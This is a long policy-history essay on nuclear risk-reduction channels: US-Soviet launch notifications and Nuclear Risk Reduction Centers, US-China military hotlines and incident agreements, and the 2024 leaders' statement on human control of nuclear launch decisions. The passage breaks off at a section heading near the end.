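The 1971 agreement came out of the SALT talks, where the two delegations had different dangers in mind. The Soviets wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, according to Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*. The Americans mainly wanted notices. The final text, reprinted in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, follows the American list fairly closely. Each government has to report:

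- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation;
- unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems;
- in advance, any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other side's direction.

The duties to report incidents and warning-system problems apply only to events that "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Officials must therefore judge how dangerous an event is before they know whether they have to report it, and the report will often be embarrassing. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly showed five missiles coming from the United States, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). To report this, Moscow would have had to admit to Washington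 that its warning system could show an attack that wasn't there. Moscow could also have argued that it had nothing to report, since no real objects had appeared and Petrov had stopped the alarm early.

The duty to announce launches required less judgement, but it covered only missiles flying towards the other country. The 1972 naval agreement required advance warning of some other launches, though the country giving the warning did not have to identify the danger as a missile. Neither agreement covered missile tests that stayed within a country's own borders.

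Urgent messages were to go over the leaders' hotline, and everything else could go by any route, including the embassies.

### From crisis centres to notice centres

In 1982 Congress told the Pentagon to study several ways of avoiding a nuclear confrontation, including a "crisis control center" proposed by Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson. The Pentagon instead proposed measures including a fax machine for the hotline and a direct link between the two militaries, and called joint American–Soviet centres premature. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) summarises the Pentagon's objections. Soviet officials might use a centre to spy or to spread false information. It could add a slow extra layer of officials "just when speed was most imperative". It would also give Moscow a recognised channel for discussing any crisis, including those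 that Soviet involvement would make worse.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group, whose members included the former defence secretary James Schlesinger and the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft. It reported in November 1983, the month of Able Archer, and recommended a round-the-clock centre in each capital. Each would have liaison officers from the other side, as a first step towards joint staffing. A Senate resolution introduced the following February suggested five functions:

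- discussing what to do if a third party used nuclear weapons;
- staying in close contact during a nuclear threat or incident that a third party had caused;
- sharing information about terrorists or other groups that might acquire nuclear weapons or materials;
- exchanging information about American and Soviet military activities that might be misunderstood in a crisis;
- holding a dialogue about nuclear doctrines, forces and activities.

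Most of this list concerns dangers outside the superpower relationship. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Soviet leaders were preoccupied with a direct conflict with the United States and with their own vulnerability. (At SALT, though, the Soviet delegation had been the one that wanted joint action against third parties.) A centre designed mainly for threats from terrorists and third countries would have depended on an American threat assessment that Moscow did not fully share.

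American and Soviet experts first discussed risk reduction centres in Geneva on 5 and 6 May 1986. The Americans proposed various roles for the centres. The Soviets said they preferred to listen, but persuaded the Americans to put the word "nuclear" in the centres' name, according to the CIA's *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986). The American suggestions included notices of military exercises, but the Soviets insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. The two sides dropped joint staffing because each centre would contain sensitive military communications equipment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*.

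It is less clear why they also left out terrorism and the dialogue on doctrine. The Pentagon had disliked the idea of a crisis role from the start. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had kept the proposal small to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. Barry Blechman, a member of the working group, published an article about the centres, "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1988, the month they opened.

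Yet Blechman himself had recommended a modest start. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) complained that no institution in either country had the job of reducing nuclear risks. They advised the centres to begin with "clearinghouse" work, exchanging the notices that existing agreements required. The staffs could start planning for nuclear terrorism later. They also thought it unwise to use the centres to settle substantive disputes. They acknowledged most of the dangers the Pentagon had raised, but considered them manageable and part of any dealings with the Soviet Union.

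The narrower version reduced those dangers further, because no foreign officers would work in the building and neither government gained a standing right to discuss the other's crises. The negotiators had removed most of the drawbacks that could keep a government from accepting the measure, along with many of the benefits the senators had hoped for.

### The agreement of 15 September 1987

The agreement has seven short articles. Each government staffs and controls its own centre. The American one is in the State Department, and the Soviet one, now Russian, is in the defence ministry. Both began work on 1 April 1988. They supplement the hotline and the embassies and have no crisis-management role, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the agreement.

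At first the centres had to handle only the notices of ballistic missile launches required by the 1971 agreement and by the 1972 naval agreement. The governments were still to report accidents and warning-system problems over the hotline. They can add other kinds of notice by new agreement, and either may send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. All messages are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise. Representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

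Unlike the hotline memorandum, this agreement includes a brief shared account of what might go wrong. In its preamble, the two governments declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and name misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident as ways one might begin. The account does not cover how likely a war was or whose conduct was making it more likely, which they still disputed.

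### A launch notice from start to finish

President Reagan proposed in 1982 that each side announce every test of a long-range missile. The Soviets at first refused to consider such measures separately from a treaty on strategic weapons, so the proposal went into the talks on START, the planned treaty to reduce those weapons. By 1988 both sides had drafted very similar wording for it. In mid-May the Americans suggested taking launch notices out of START and signing them separately, according to the White House (1988), and the foreign ministers signed the resulting agreement in Moscow on 31 May. START took three more years. The two sides had separated the hotline from the disarmament talks in the same way in 1963.

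The following example is invented, but the rules come from the 1987 and 1988 agreements. Suppose the Soviet navy plans to fire a missile on 10 June 1989 from a submarine in the Barents Sea at a test range in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

A plan to launch any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile is enough to trigger the rule, whatever the missile's direction. The country planning the launch must give notice at least 24 hours ahead.

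The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine launch, it need only give the sea or the quarter of an ocean, so it doesn't reveal the submarine's exact position. The impact area can be a circle around a given point, with a size the sender chooses. The notice does not have to include the purpose of the test.

An operator at the centre in Moscow first contacts Washington on the "orderwire", a text link operators use to coordinate, and then sends the page by fax over a satellite circuit. A security device encrypts the page by combining the signal with random data from a floppy disk. The two sides exchange the encryption material through their embassies, much as they did with the hotline's paper tapes.

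Each side sends notifications in its own language, so the staff in Washington translate the Russian ones and pass them to the agencies that need them. Today they do this immediately, at any hour.

The launch notice is valid for four days, starting on the date it gives. The Soviet navy can fire on any day from 10 to 13 June, or cancel the test, without sending another message. To fire on 14 June, it has to send a new notice. When American sensors detect a missile rising from the Barents Sea on 12 June and heading for Kamchatka, the officers on duty should already know about the test.

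A notification can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket after telling the Russian foreign ministry about it through established procedures. For reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the crews who ran Russia's early-warning system, and some Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry, although messages can also go astray within a ministry.

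### Fixed triggers and formats

A government can send a launch notice without admitting that the launch is suspicious or that something has gone wrong, because both sides test missiles lawfully and regularly and the rule covers every long-range launch. Under a rule like the one for accidents in the 1971 agreement, a government giving notice would have conceded that its test might look like an attack. The two sides could also have argued over whether an unreported test had been dangerous enough to report.

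Because the political decision was made once, in 1988, no one also has to decide, when relations are bad, whether sending a message is wise. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as in effect "preauthorized", so senior officials do not have to pick up the telephone each time.

The receiving officers do not have to judge the purpose of a launch. One may think the Americans are practising for a first strike, and another may think they are checking that old missiles still work, but both can check whether the launch matches the date, place and direction in the notice. Under the rule, an unannounced launch is a clear violation whatever the reason for it.

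A government planning an attack would gain little by announcing a test as cover, because the notice accounts only for a missile that flies where the sender said it would, and radar can track the missile. A more serious drawback is that the other side learns from the notice when and where to point its sensors. This probably mattered little to the superpowers, which already watched each other's tests closely, but it may matter more to a country that has kept its tests more private.

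Routine notification works best for planned events. Nobody can give 24 hours' notice of an accident, and a report sent afterwards has to include at least some of what went wrong.

Other rivals have also agreed to notify each other of launches, including India and Pakistan and, since 2009, Russia and China. The agreement between India and Pakistan is useful evidence that such measures don't require a shared threat assessment, since few pairs of governments disagree more sharply about who threatens whom.

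### How many messages

The centres soon handled more than launch notices. In December 1987 the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and they used the centres to exchange its inspection notices and data. START I (1991) and New START (2010) added many more notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov published the following figures, some of them from the American centre's director.

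| Period | What the figure covers | Messages sent and received |
|---|---|---|
| First year | INF Treaty and the 1988 launch agreement | 1,800 |
| First ten years | Nearly 20 agreements, including START I | 15,000 |
| 2017–2019 | INF Treaty alone, in its last years | 20 |
| By early 2023 | New START alone | More than 25,000 |
| 2022 | New START alone | 2,073 (1,182 sent by the United States, 891 received) |

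The total for the first ten years is not broken down by treaty, so START I's share is unknown. In 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the United States and Russia exchanged almost six New START messages a day, about as many as in earlier years.

These numbers show that the channel worked but, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge, not that it reduced nuclear risk. Most of the messages were also for checking that each side kept to agreed limits on weapons, rather than for building confidence, and such limits require far more agreement than a launch notice does. But sending several messages a day keeps a centre's staff in practice, while the hotline carries so few real messages that its staff need tests to stay in practice.

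### Messages outside the routine

On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. A military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Russia through the risk reduction centre that the alert was "not directed at Russia". President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day. It isn't known whether the message affected what he did, and he could have learned about the attacks from television. Still, the episode shows why the clause on goodwill messages was useful, because the channel was staffed and working when a crisis came, even though it was not supposed to manage crises.

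In June 2013 the two governments extended the centres to computer security. Obama and Putin (2013), in their *Joint Statement*, named political-military, criminal and terrorist threats to information technology, or from its use, as serious challenges to security. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three new links, which work at different levels:

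- The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- The risk reduction centres would carry formal inquiries about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern".
- A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, in case an incident became a crisis.

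The 2013 measures are the nearest precedent for notices between rivals about software, but they lack almost everything that made launch notices easy. Each government decides which incidents are "of national concern". The government that suffered the incident normally writes first, to the government it suspects. To answer, the suspected government may have to admit an operation or reveal how much it knows about criminals on its territory. This makes the measures more like the accident clauses of 1971 than like launch notices, although the equipment is better.

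The centre's records suggest light use, with 26 cyber notices handled from 2017 to 2022. That total combines messages with Russia and messages under a separate arrangement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The centre first used that arrangement to report on the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached American government agencies through a software update.

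In the best-known message, sent in October 2016, President Barack Obama warned Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American presidential election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the warning as a use of the leaders' hotline, but American press reports from late 2016 said that it went through the cyber link between the risk reduction centres. By the time of the warning, hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails and the leaks had begun.

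The message was a warning to a suspected culprit, whichever line carried it, and the Russian government denied any interference. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the warning prevented anything worse. The channel could deliver the accusation quickly and privately to the right people, but the two sides still disagreed about what had happened.

### The Joint Data Exchange Center

In the 1988 system, each government announces its own plans. The two governments later tried to go further and share what their early-warning systems detected, as President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998. They hoped to reduce the danger of a launch based on a false warning, a danger the Norwegian rocket had made vivid.

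A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would work there together around the clock, and 62 more Russians would support them. The centre would first cover launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles, then expand in phases to shorter-range missiles, space rockets and launches by other countries. In December 2000 the two governments signed a second memorandum, on notices before and after each launch. It covered space rockets as well as ballistic missiles that flew more than 500 kilometres, and the notice after a launch was due within 48 hours.

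The centre never opened. The June memorandum needed a further agreement to put it into practice, and the talks stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration prioritised missile defence. The negotiators also failed to settle who would pay, who would be liable for damage and which taxes would apply. Russia refused to carry out the December memorandum as long as the United States was developing missile defences with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration tried again, but both governments gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

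Alberque and colleagues conclude that broad, intrusive schemes often fail because the parties lack shared security interests, while modest agreements with clear terms last. The joint centre partly fits this pattern. Russia considered American missile defence a danger in itself and used the notices as leverage against it. But taxes and liability also delay projects between friendly governments, so the missile defence dispute may not have been the only one that stopped the centre.

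The joint centre was also more demanding than a launch notice. A government that shares its warning data shows its rival what its sensors can detect and, by omission, what they miss. It also has to decide how far to believe the rival's data. Joint staffing had already proved unacceptable in 1987, even for a building that would have held only communications equipment.

### After New START

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and said it would resume carrying out the treaty only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. The United States alone kept sending the treaty's notifications until June, hoping to draw Russia back. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals, though some older duties to notify each other remain.

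| Notice | Agreement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a long-range missile, at least 24 hours ahead | 1988 | In force; both sides still send notices |
| One major exercise a year with heavy bombers, at least 14 days ahead | 1989 | In force |
| Data, movements and inspections of strategic weapons | New START, 2010 | Ended; Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and US notices stopped in June 2023 |
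| Launches before and after the event, including space rockets | Memorandum of December 2000 | Never put into practice |

Alberque and colleagues report that the State Department has confirmed that the agreements of 1988 and 1989 "remain in force independent of New START". They know of no disruption to the launch notices since 1988, although governments publish little about compliance. The American centre's director told Gottemoeller and Zhukov in 2023 that the operators test the line every two hours.

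The launch notices probably survived because the governments separated them from START in May 1988. The separate agreement has no end date, and a government must give twelve months' written notice to leave it, according to the text in the U.S. Department of State's commentary. If the duty to notify had existed only in START I, it would have lapsed with that treaty in December 2009, and the governments would have had to renegotiate it each time a weapons treaty expired.

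The United States has not always relied on notification alone. When Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed an intercontinental missile test that it could have announced through the centre as usual. American officials evidently thought that even a correctly announced launch might be misread that week.

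## US–China military channels and why they often went unused

The Soviet Union disliked American patrols near its coasts, but Soviet ships also gathered intelligence off the American coasts, so safety rules protected both sides' patrols. China in the 1990s had almost no comparable patrols to protect. The United States offered it measures derived from the Cold War ones, but these were meant to make American patrols safer, and Beijing wanted those patrols to stop.

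### The agreement of January 1998

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article by a consultant to the American delegation, the delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they recalled the Cold War and implied a relationship the Americans did not want with China. Pedrozo, who worked in the Pentagon during the negotiations, writes that American officials also rejected calls for a full agreement on the 1972 model.

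The consultant's article says that the 1998 text took over many of the 1972 provisions, mainly those on how the two sides would meet. Ross points out in *The Japan-China Maritime and Air Communication Mechanism* that the two navies did not commit to refrain from risky behaviour.

| | US–Soviet, 1972 | US–China, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The two governments | The two defence ministries |
| Rules of conduct | Duties to keep clear; no simulated attacks | None |
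| Special signals between ships | Yes | None |
| Meetings | Yearly and private | Yearly and private, with working groups and extra sessions after an incident |
| What the delegations discussed | Particular manoeuvres | Particular manoeuvres (the Americans); sovereignty (the Chinese) |

The agreement's stated purpose was to promote common understanding of what the two forces did "when operating in accordance with international law", but the two governments disagreed about what the law allowed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may claim an exclusive economic zone up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where it controls fishing, oil and other resources. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, holds that any country's forces may gather intelligence there without the coastal state's permission. China regards such surveillance as a hostile act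 that breaches the convention's provisions on peaceful use. Pedrozo finds no legal basis for the Chinese reading, though several other states also claim more than economic rights in their zones.

At the meetings, according to Ross, the Americans would ask about a particular tactic and the Chinese would answer that their forces had acted because of American operations in China's zone. A Soviet admiral could admit that his destroyer had come too close without conceding anything about American policy, but a Chinese officer who discussed only the distance between two aircraft would have implied that the American one was entitled to be there.

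### The EP-3 collision

On 23 March 2001 a Chinese frigate ordered the *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, to leave China's economic zone in the Yellow Sea. Nine days later an American EP-3, a propeller plane that intercepts radio and radar signals, collided with one of two Chinese fighters following it near Hainan Island. The exact times below come from the Chinese foreign ministry's account, and most of what is known about the rest of that day comes from American officials.

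| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 9:07 a.m. | The planes collide about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, ejects but is lost at sea. |
| Next 26 minutes | The American pilot regains control of the falling plane. The crew sends distress calls and destroys secret equipment and papers. |
| 9:33 a.m. | The EP-3 lands without clearance at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan. China detains the 24 people on board. |
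| Rest of the day | American diplomats telephone Chinese officials and get no useful answer. |
| Evening | The foreign ministry receives the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and blames the American pilot. |
| 3 April, night | The American defence attaché sees the crew for the first time. |
| 4 April | President Jiang Zemin demands an apology and leaves for a tour of Latin America. |
| 11 April | Prueher delivers a letter of regret. |
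| 12 April | The crew flies home. |

The Americans said the fighter had made several dangerously close passes, and the Chinese said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into it. The disagreement was predictable, as the American and Soviet navies had a similar argument over the *Walker* in 1967. The twelve hours of near silence were more worrying, because Washington did not know then what China intended to do with the crew. The leaders' hotline of 1998 is not known to have been used.

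Chinese officials could have taken the embassy's call, but they may have lacked permission. Anyone who answered would have had to say something about the crew and about who was to blame, probably before the leadership had decided its position on either. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation from Chinese records, but it fits both the silence and the firm line Beijing took once it began to talk.

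The 1998 agreement had no procedure for the first hours after a collision. The two militaries used it to discuss the EP-3 collision at a special meeting in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December, but the crew had gone home long before. The US–Soviet agreement of 1989 on dangerous military activities would have suited the emergency better, because it set out duties towards stranded crews and their equipment. China had no such duties towards the EP-3's crew, and it kept the plane until July, when the Americans took it home in pieces.

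The letter that ended the crisis was what Sunstein would call an incompletely theorized agreement. The United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but it did not apologise for the flight or accept blame for the collision. Beijing could present the letter as an apology and Washington could deny that it was one, without either having to change its view of who had caused the danger.

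### Rules for ships and aircraft, 2014–15

The 1998 agreement lacked the signals that American and Soviet captains had used to tell each other what they were doing. In 1994, the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regional forum of navies, considered a multilateral version of the 1972 agreement and found too many drawbacks. It kept the idea of signals, and a working group produced a code for them in 2000. In April 2014, at a meeting that the Chinese navy hosted in Qingdao, 21 navies agreed to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which China had opposed.

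That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on the safety of air and maritime encounters, which reaffirmed international rules both countries already accepted. One annex defined terms, and another set out rules for ships that meet at sea, including a rule, taken from the 1972 agreement, against simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes. Ten months later they added an annex on encounters between aircraft. China and the United States now had, on paper, most of what the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1972.

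Dangerous encounters continued. In October 2023 a Chinese fighter flew very close to an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea at night, and the Pentagon published video of the encounter. The Pentagon also said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, who believed that Chinese pilots had orders to be more aggressive and that Beijing wanted "to create tense, uncomfortable situations" so that American and allied forces would leave.

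Paparo had an interest in presenting the intercepts as a deliberate policy, and no published Chinese order confirms his account. But it is plausible, because American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after relations improved at the end of 2023, which suggests a change in policy rather than in pilots' skill. If he was right, China was using the risk of a collision much as Soviet captains had used contact with American ships in the Black Sea in 1988, and a rule against creating that risk would have deprived it of a useful tool.

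### The Chinese objection to safety rules

In June 2023 the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a security conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. For a government that takes this position, a safety rule has a drawback, labelled m in the acceptance condition. If American crews can count on Chinese interceptors to fly predictably, each flight is less dangerous and the United States can fly more often. China would be helping to protect planes that are collecting information for use against it in a war.

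Americans and their allies recognise this problem when the positions are reversed. Ross warned Japan that a similar communication system with China might embolden Chinese forces around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Chinese crews could press harder if they trusted Japan to use the system to defuse a confrontation. Li's concern was American ships, but both assumed that making a confrontation safer can encourage the side applying pressure.

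The objection depends on danger keeping the Americans away, and the evidence for that is poor. The EP-3 collision killed a Chinese pilot, nearly killed 24 Americans and gave China a secret plane to examine, yet the United States resumed its surveillance flights within weeks, in May 2001. Pressure short of a collision may sometimes have worked better. Pedrozo complains that in 2010 Washington kept the carrier *George Washington* out of exercises in the Yellow Sea after Beijing objected, although the carrier went there later that year. Even if the flights never stop, China may also hope to discourage American allies or to make its legal claim look more credible by enforcing it.

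### The suspension of August 2022 and the refused call

On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States: calls between commanders of regional forces, meetings of defence policy officials, and the maritime consultations set up in 1998. It also suspended talks on climate change, illegal drugs and other subjects. China called these steps countermeasures to the visit.

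Six months later, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against what China said was a civilian airship.

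Suspending talks can show resolve. Breaking off talks that make an accident less likely shows more resolve than breaking off talks both sides consider useless, because it raises the risk for both. This is a mild form of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and it works better on a rival that is more anxious to talk. China's refusal to talk looked reckless to American officials, because a crisis link exists for times when relations are bad. They also said often and publicly that they wanted the channels open, which probably made closing them more attractive.

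The United States used the same tactic in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the yearly naval review from May to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. But the review still took place that year. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, it also continued during the early 1980s while all other contacts between the US and Soviet militaries were suspended. Both navies had come to see it as worth keeping even while punishing each other. By contrast, the US–China maritime consultations were among the first contacts that Beijing cut.

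It is harder to show that the suspension made the sea or the air more dangerous. The increase in risky intercepts that the Pentagon reported began in late 2021, when the consultations were still taking place. The meetings were not preventing such behaviour, so cancelling them may have had little effect on daily safety. The greater loss was in emergencies, when officers who had met in person might have been quicker to take a call.

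Calls between the two militaries served their purpose in October 2020 and January 2021, when General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned General Li Zuocheng, the chief of China's Joint Staff Department. Milley later told the Senate that he had called to reassure the Chinese because American intelligence led him to believe they were worried about an American attack. The two men did not have to agree on whether the worry was reasonable. The calls depended on Milley knowing about it and Li answering, and Beijing was not refusing contact at the time.

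The person who answers also needs some authority to act. In 2021 Austin tried to speak to Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces. China instead offered its defence minister, whose title matched Austin's but who had less authority than Xu. Ross raised the same problem for a Japanese hotline, which would need someone in Beijing who could "speak with authority" and had access to the government, party and army. New equipment, such as the secure video link the United States and China agreed on in 2014, does not solve this problem, because a video call can also go unanswered.

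Xi agreed to reopen the military channels when he met Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, and China's defence ministry repeated the commitment on 30 November. A year later, only days after Biden and Xi had met in Peru, Li's successor, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that this was the first breakdown in the talks in a year. This time China kept some channels open, and the maritime consultations continued in Shanghai in April 2025.

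### Pedrozo's case and the replies to it

After each run of incidents, some American officers and scholars have proposed an agreement with China modeled on the 1972 agreement. Admiral Timothy Keating supported one in 2007, when the Senate was considering him for the Pacific command, and the retired admiral Eric McVadon did so in 2009. Pedrozo argued against it in 2012.

Pedrozo's legal argument is the strongest. The United States and the Soviet Union both had worldwide naval interests and wanted free access to the oceans. When they disagreed over the Black Sea, they settled the dispute by agreeing on the law. China and the United States have no such common interest. Pedrozo expected Beijing to use negotiations to demand fixed distances, as the Soviets had, and to measure them from Chinese territory. Beijing would then use a measure meant to make surveillance safer to press for fewer surveillance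 flights, and eventually for none.

Pedrozo also observed that most of the ships that harassed American vessels between 2005 and 2009 did not belong to the Chinese navy. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship. Two of them were commercial cargo ships, which tried to snag the *Impeccable*'s tow cable and then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to brake hard. Two months later fishing boats came within ninety feet of a similar ship, the *Victorious*, whose crew turned a water hose on them. An agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships or the fishing boats. Pedrozo thought it would also raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as the equal of the American one, and give a Cold War label to a relationship that both governments said they wanted to improve. Captains already had international rules for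 avoiding collisions, which Admiral Gary Roughead, then the head of the US Navy, had said were enough.

Some of Pedrozo's argument is out of date. He described a Chinese navy with no aircraft carriers, and it now has three. He also wrote that Chinese military pilots had flown more professionally since 2001, which was no longer true in the early 2020s. He thought China might accept foreign military activity in exclusive economic zones once its own navy operated far from home, just as the Soviet Union had changed its position on innocent passage. China now has such a navy but still objects. The point about fishing boats and cargo ships is at least as good a reason for a broader agreement as for no agreement, and it is why Ross recommended that Japan include its coast guard and fisheries officials in its talks with China.

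Supporters of an agreement reply that shared rules still reduce miscalculation when two captains meet unexpectedly, even if their governments disagree about the law. Pedrozo accepts this in theory. But most of the rules have existed since 2014, so the argument is now about what would make China follow them. The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes an agreement between the two governments, signed at a summit, because the party leadership has repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off contacts it had agreed to. This might help, but Xi himself made the November 2023 commitment, and his defence minister still refused a meeting a year later.

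The article also recommends restoring the privacy of the Soviet reviews. An American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him. A Chinese admiral is unlikely to do this after the Pentagon has put the video online. Ross gave Japan nearly the opposite advice. He suggested publicising its version of any incident before the private meeting began, since public attention might restrain China more than a military response. American officials have seen evidence both that Chinese pilots were following orders and that they were careless. Publicity makes sense if the pilots are following orders, because it makes the policy less attractive to their leaders. If they are careless, a private complaint gives their commanders a chance to correct them without losing face.

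### The memorandum promised in September 2026

After the Washington summit of September 2026, China said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu reported that the commitment to sign appeared in the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page readout, while both governments spoke of speeding up work on military crisis communications. *Sing Tao Daily* reported that Paparo had met Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, at a conference in Canada three weeks before the summit. China had cancelled talks at this level in 2022.

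Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry called it the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group and said they had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed. According to the American account, summarised in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they also discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Neither account mentions a signature. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post's sources, reported that the two sides were trying to finish before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and that divisions inside the American administration were slowing them down. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which Washington asked for a channel and Beijing held back, but the sources are unnamed.

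The presidents met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the memorandum, which appears to be unsigned as of early December 2026.

The two governments have not published a draft of the memorandum, so outsiders can't tell whether it names an office in each capital that must answer at any hour, or what that office may say before the leadership decides its position. In 2001 the main problem was probably that officials lacked the authority to answer. In 2022 and 2023 China had people who could have talked but chose to keep them silent, so the memorandum would also need a promise to keep the link open during political disputes. Such a promise would be hard to enforce. Disputes over Taiwan have most often led Beijing to stop military talks, and in Shenzhen Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the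 right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations.

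## Human control of nuclear launch decisions: the 2024 statement and its 2026 successor

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments published accounts saying that the presidents upheld "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Days after the meeting, China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart in Laos.

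### Three accounts of one meeting

The presidents issued no joint text. The American wording is in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese side posted two English texts the next day: the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), time-stamped 8:28 a.m., and a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), time-stamped 12:04 p.m.

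| Subject | White House | Chinese readout, 8:28 a.m. | Chinese overview, 12:04 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the nuclear decision | The leaders "affirmed" the need | The presidents "stressed" the need | The presidents "affirmed" the need |
| Risks and safety of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| AI in the military | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |
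| International cooperation on AI | Included | Included | Included |

The words about the nuclear decision are identical in all three texts, so negotiators had almost certainly settled them beforehand. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" may be a translator's choice, and neither verb creates a duty. The omissions matter more, because someone who read only the first Chinese text would not learn that the presidents had discussed military AI. But the ministry supplied the missing passages within four hours, so a disagreement over them is unlikely.

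The sentence does not mention AI and concerns it only because the surrounding passage does, though Reuters' headline, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), made the connection explicit. Read literally, the sentence would also rule out a simple automatic trigger without AI. The word "maintain" implies that humans already had control, so neither country had to change anything.

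### From the 2022 pledge to Lima

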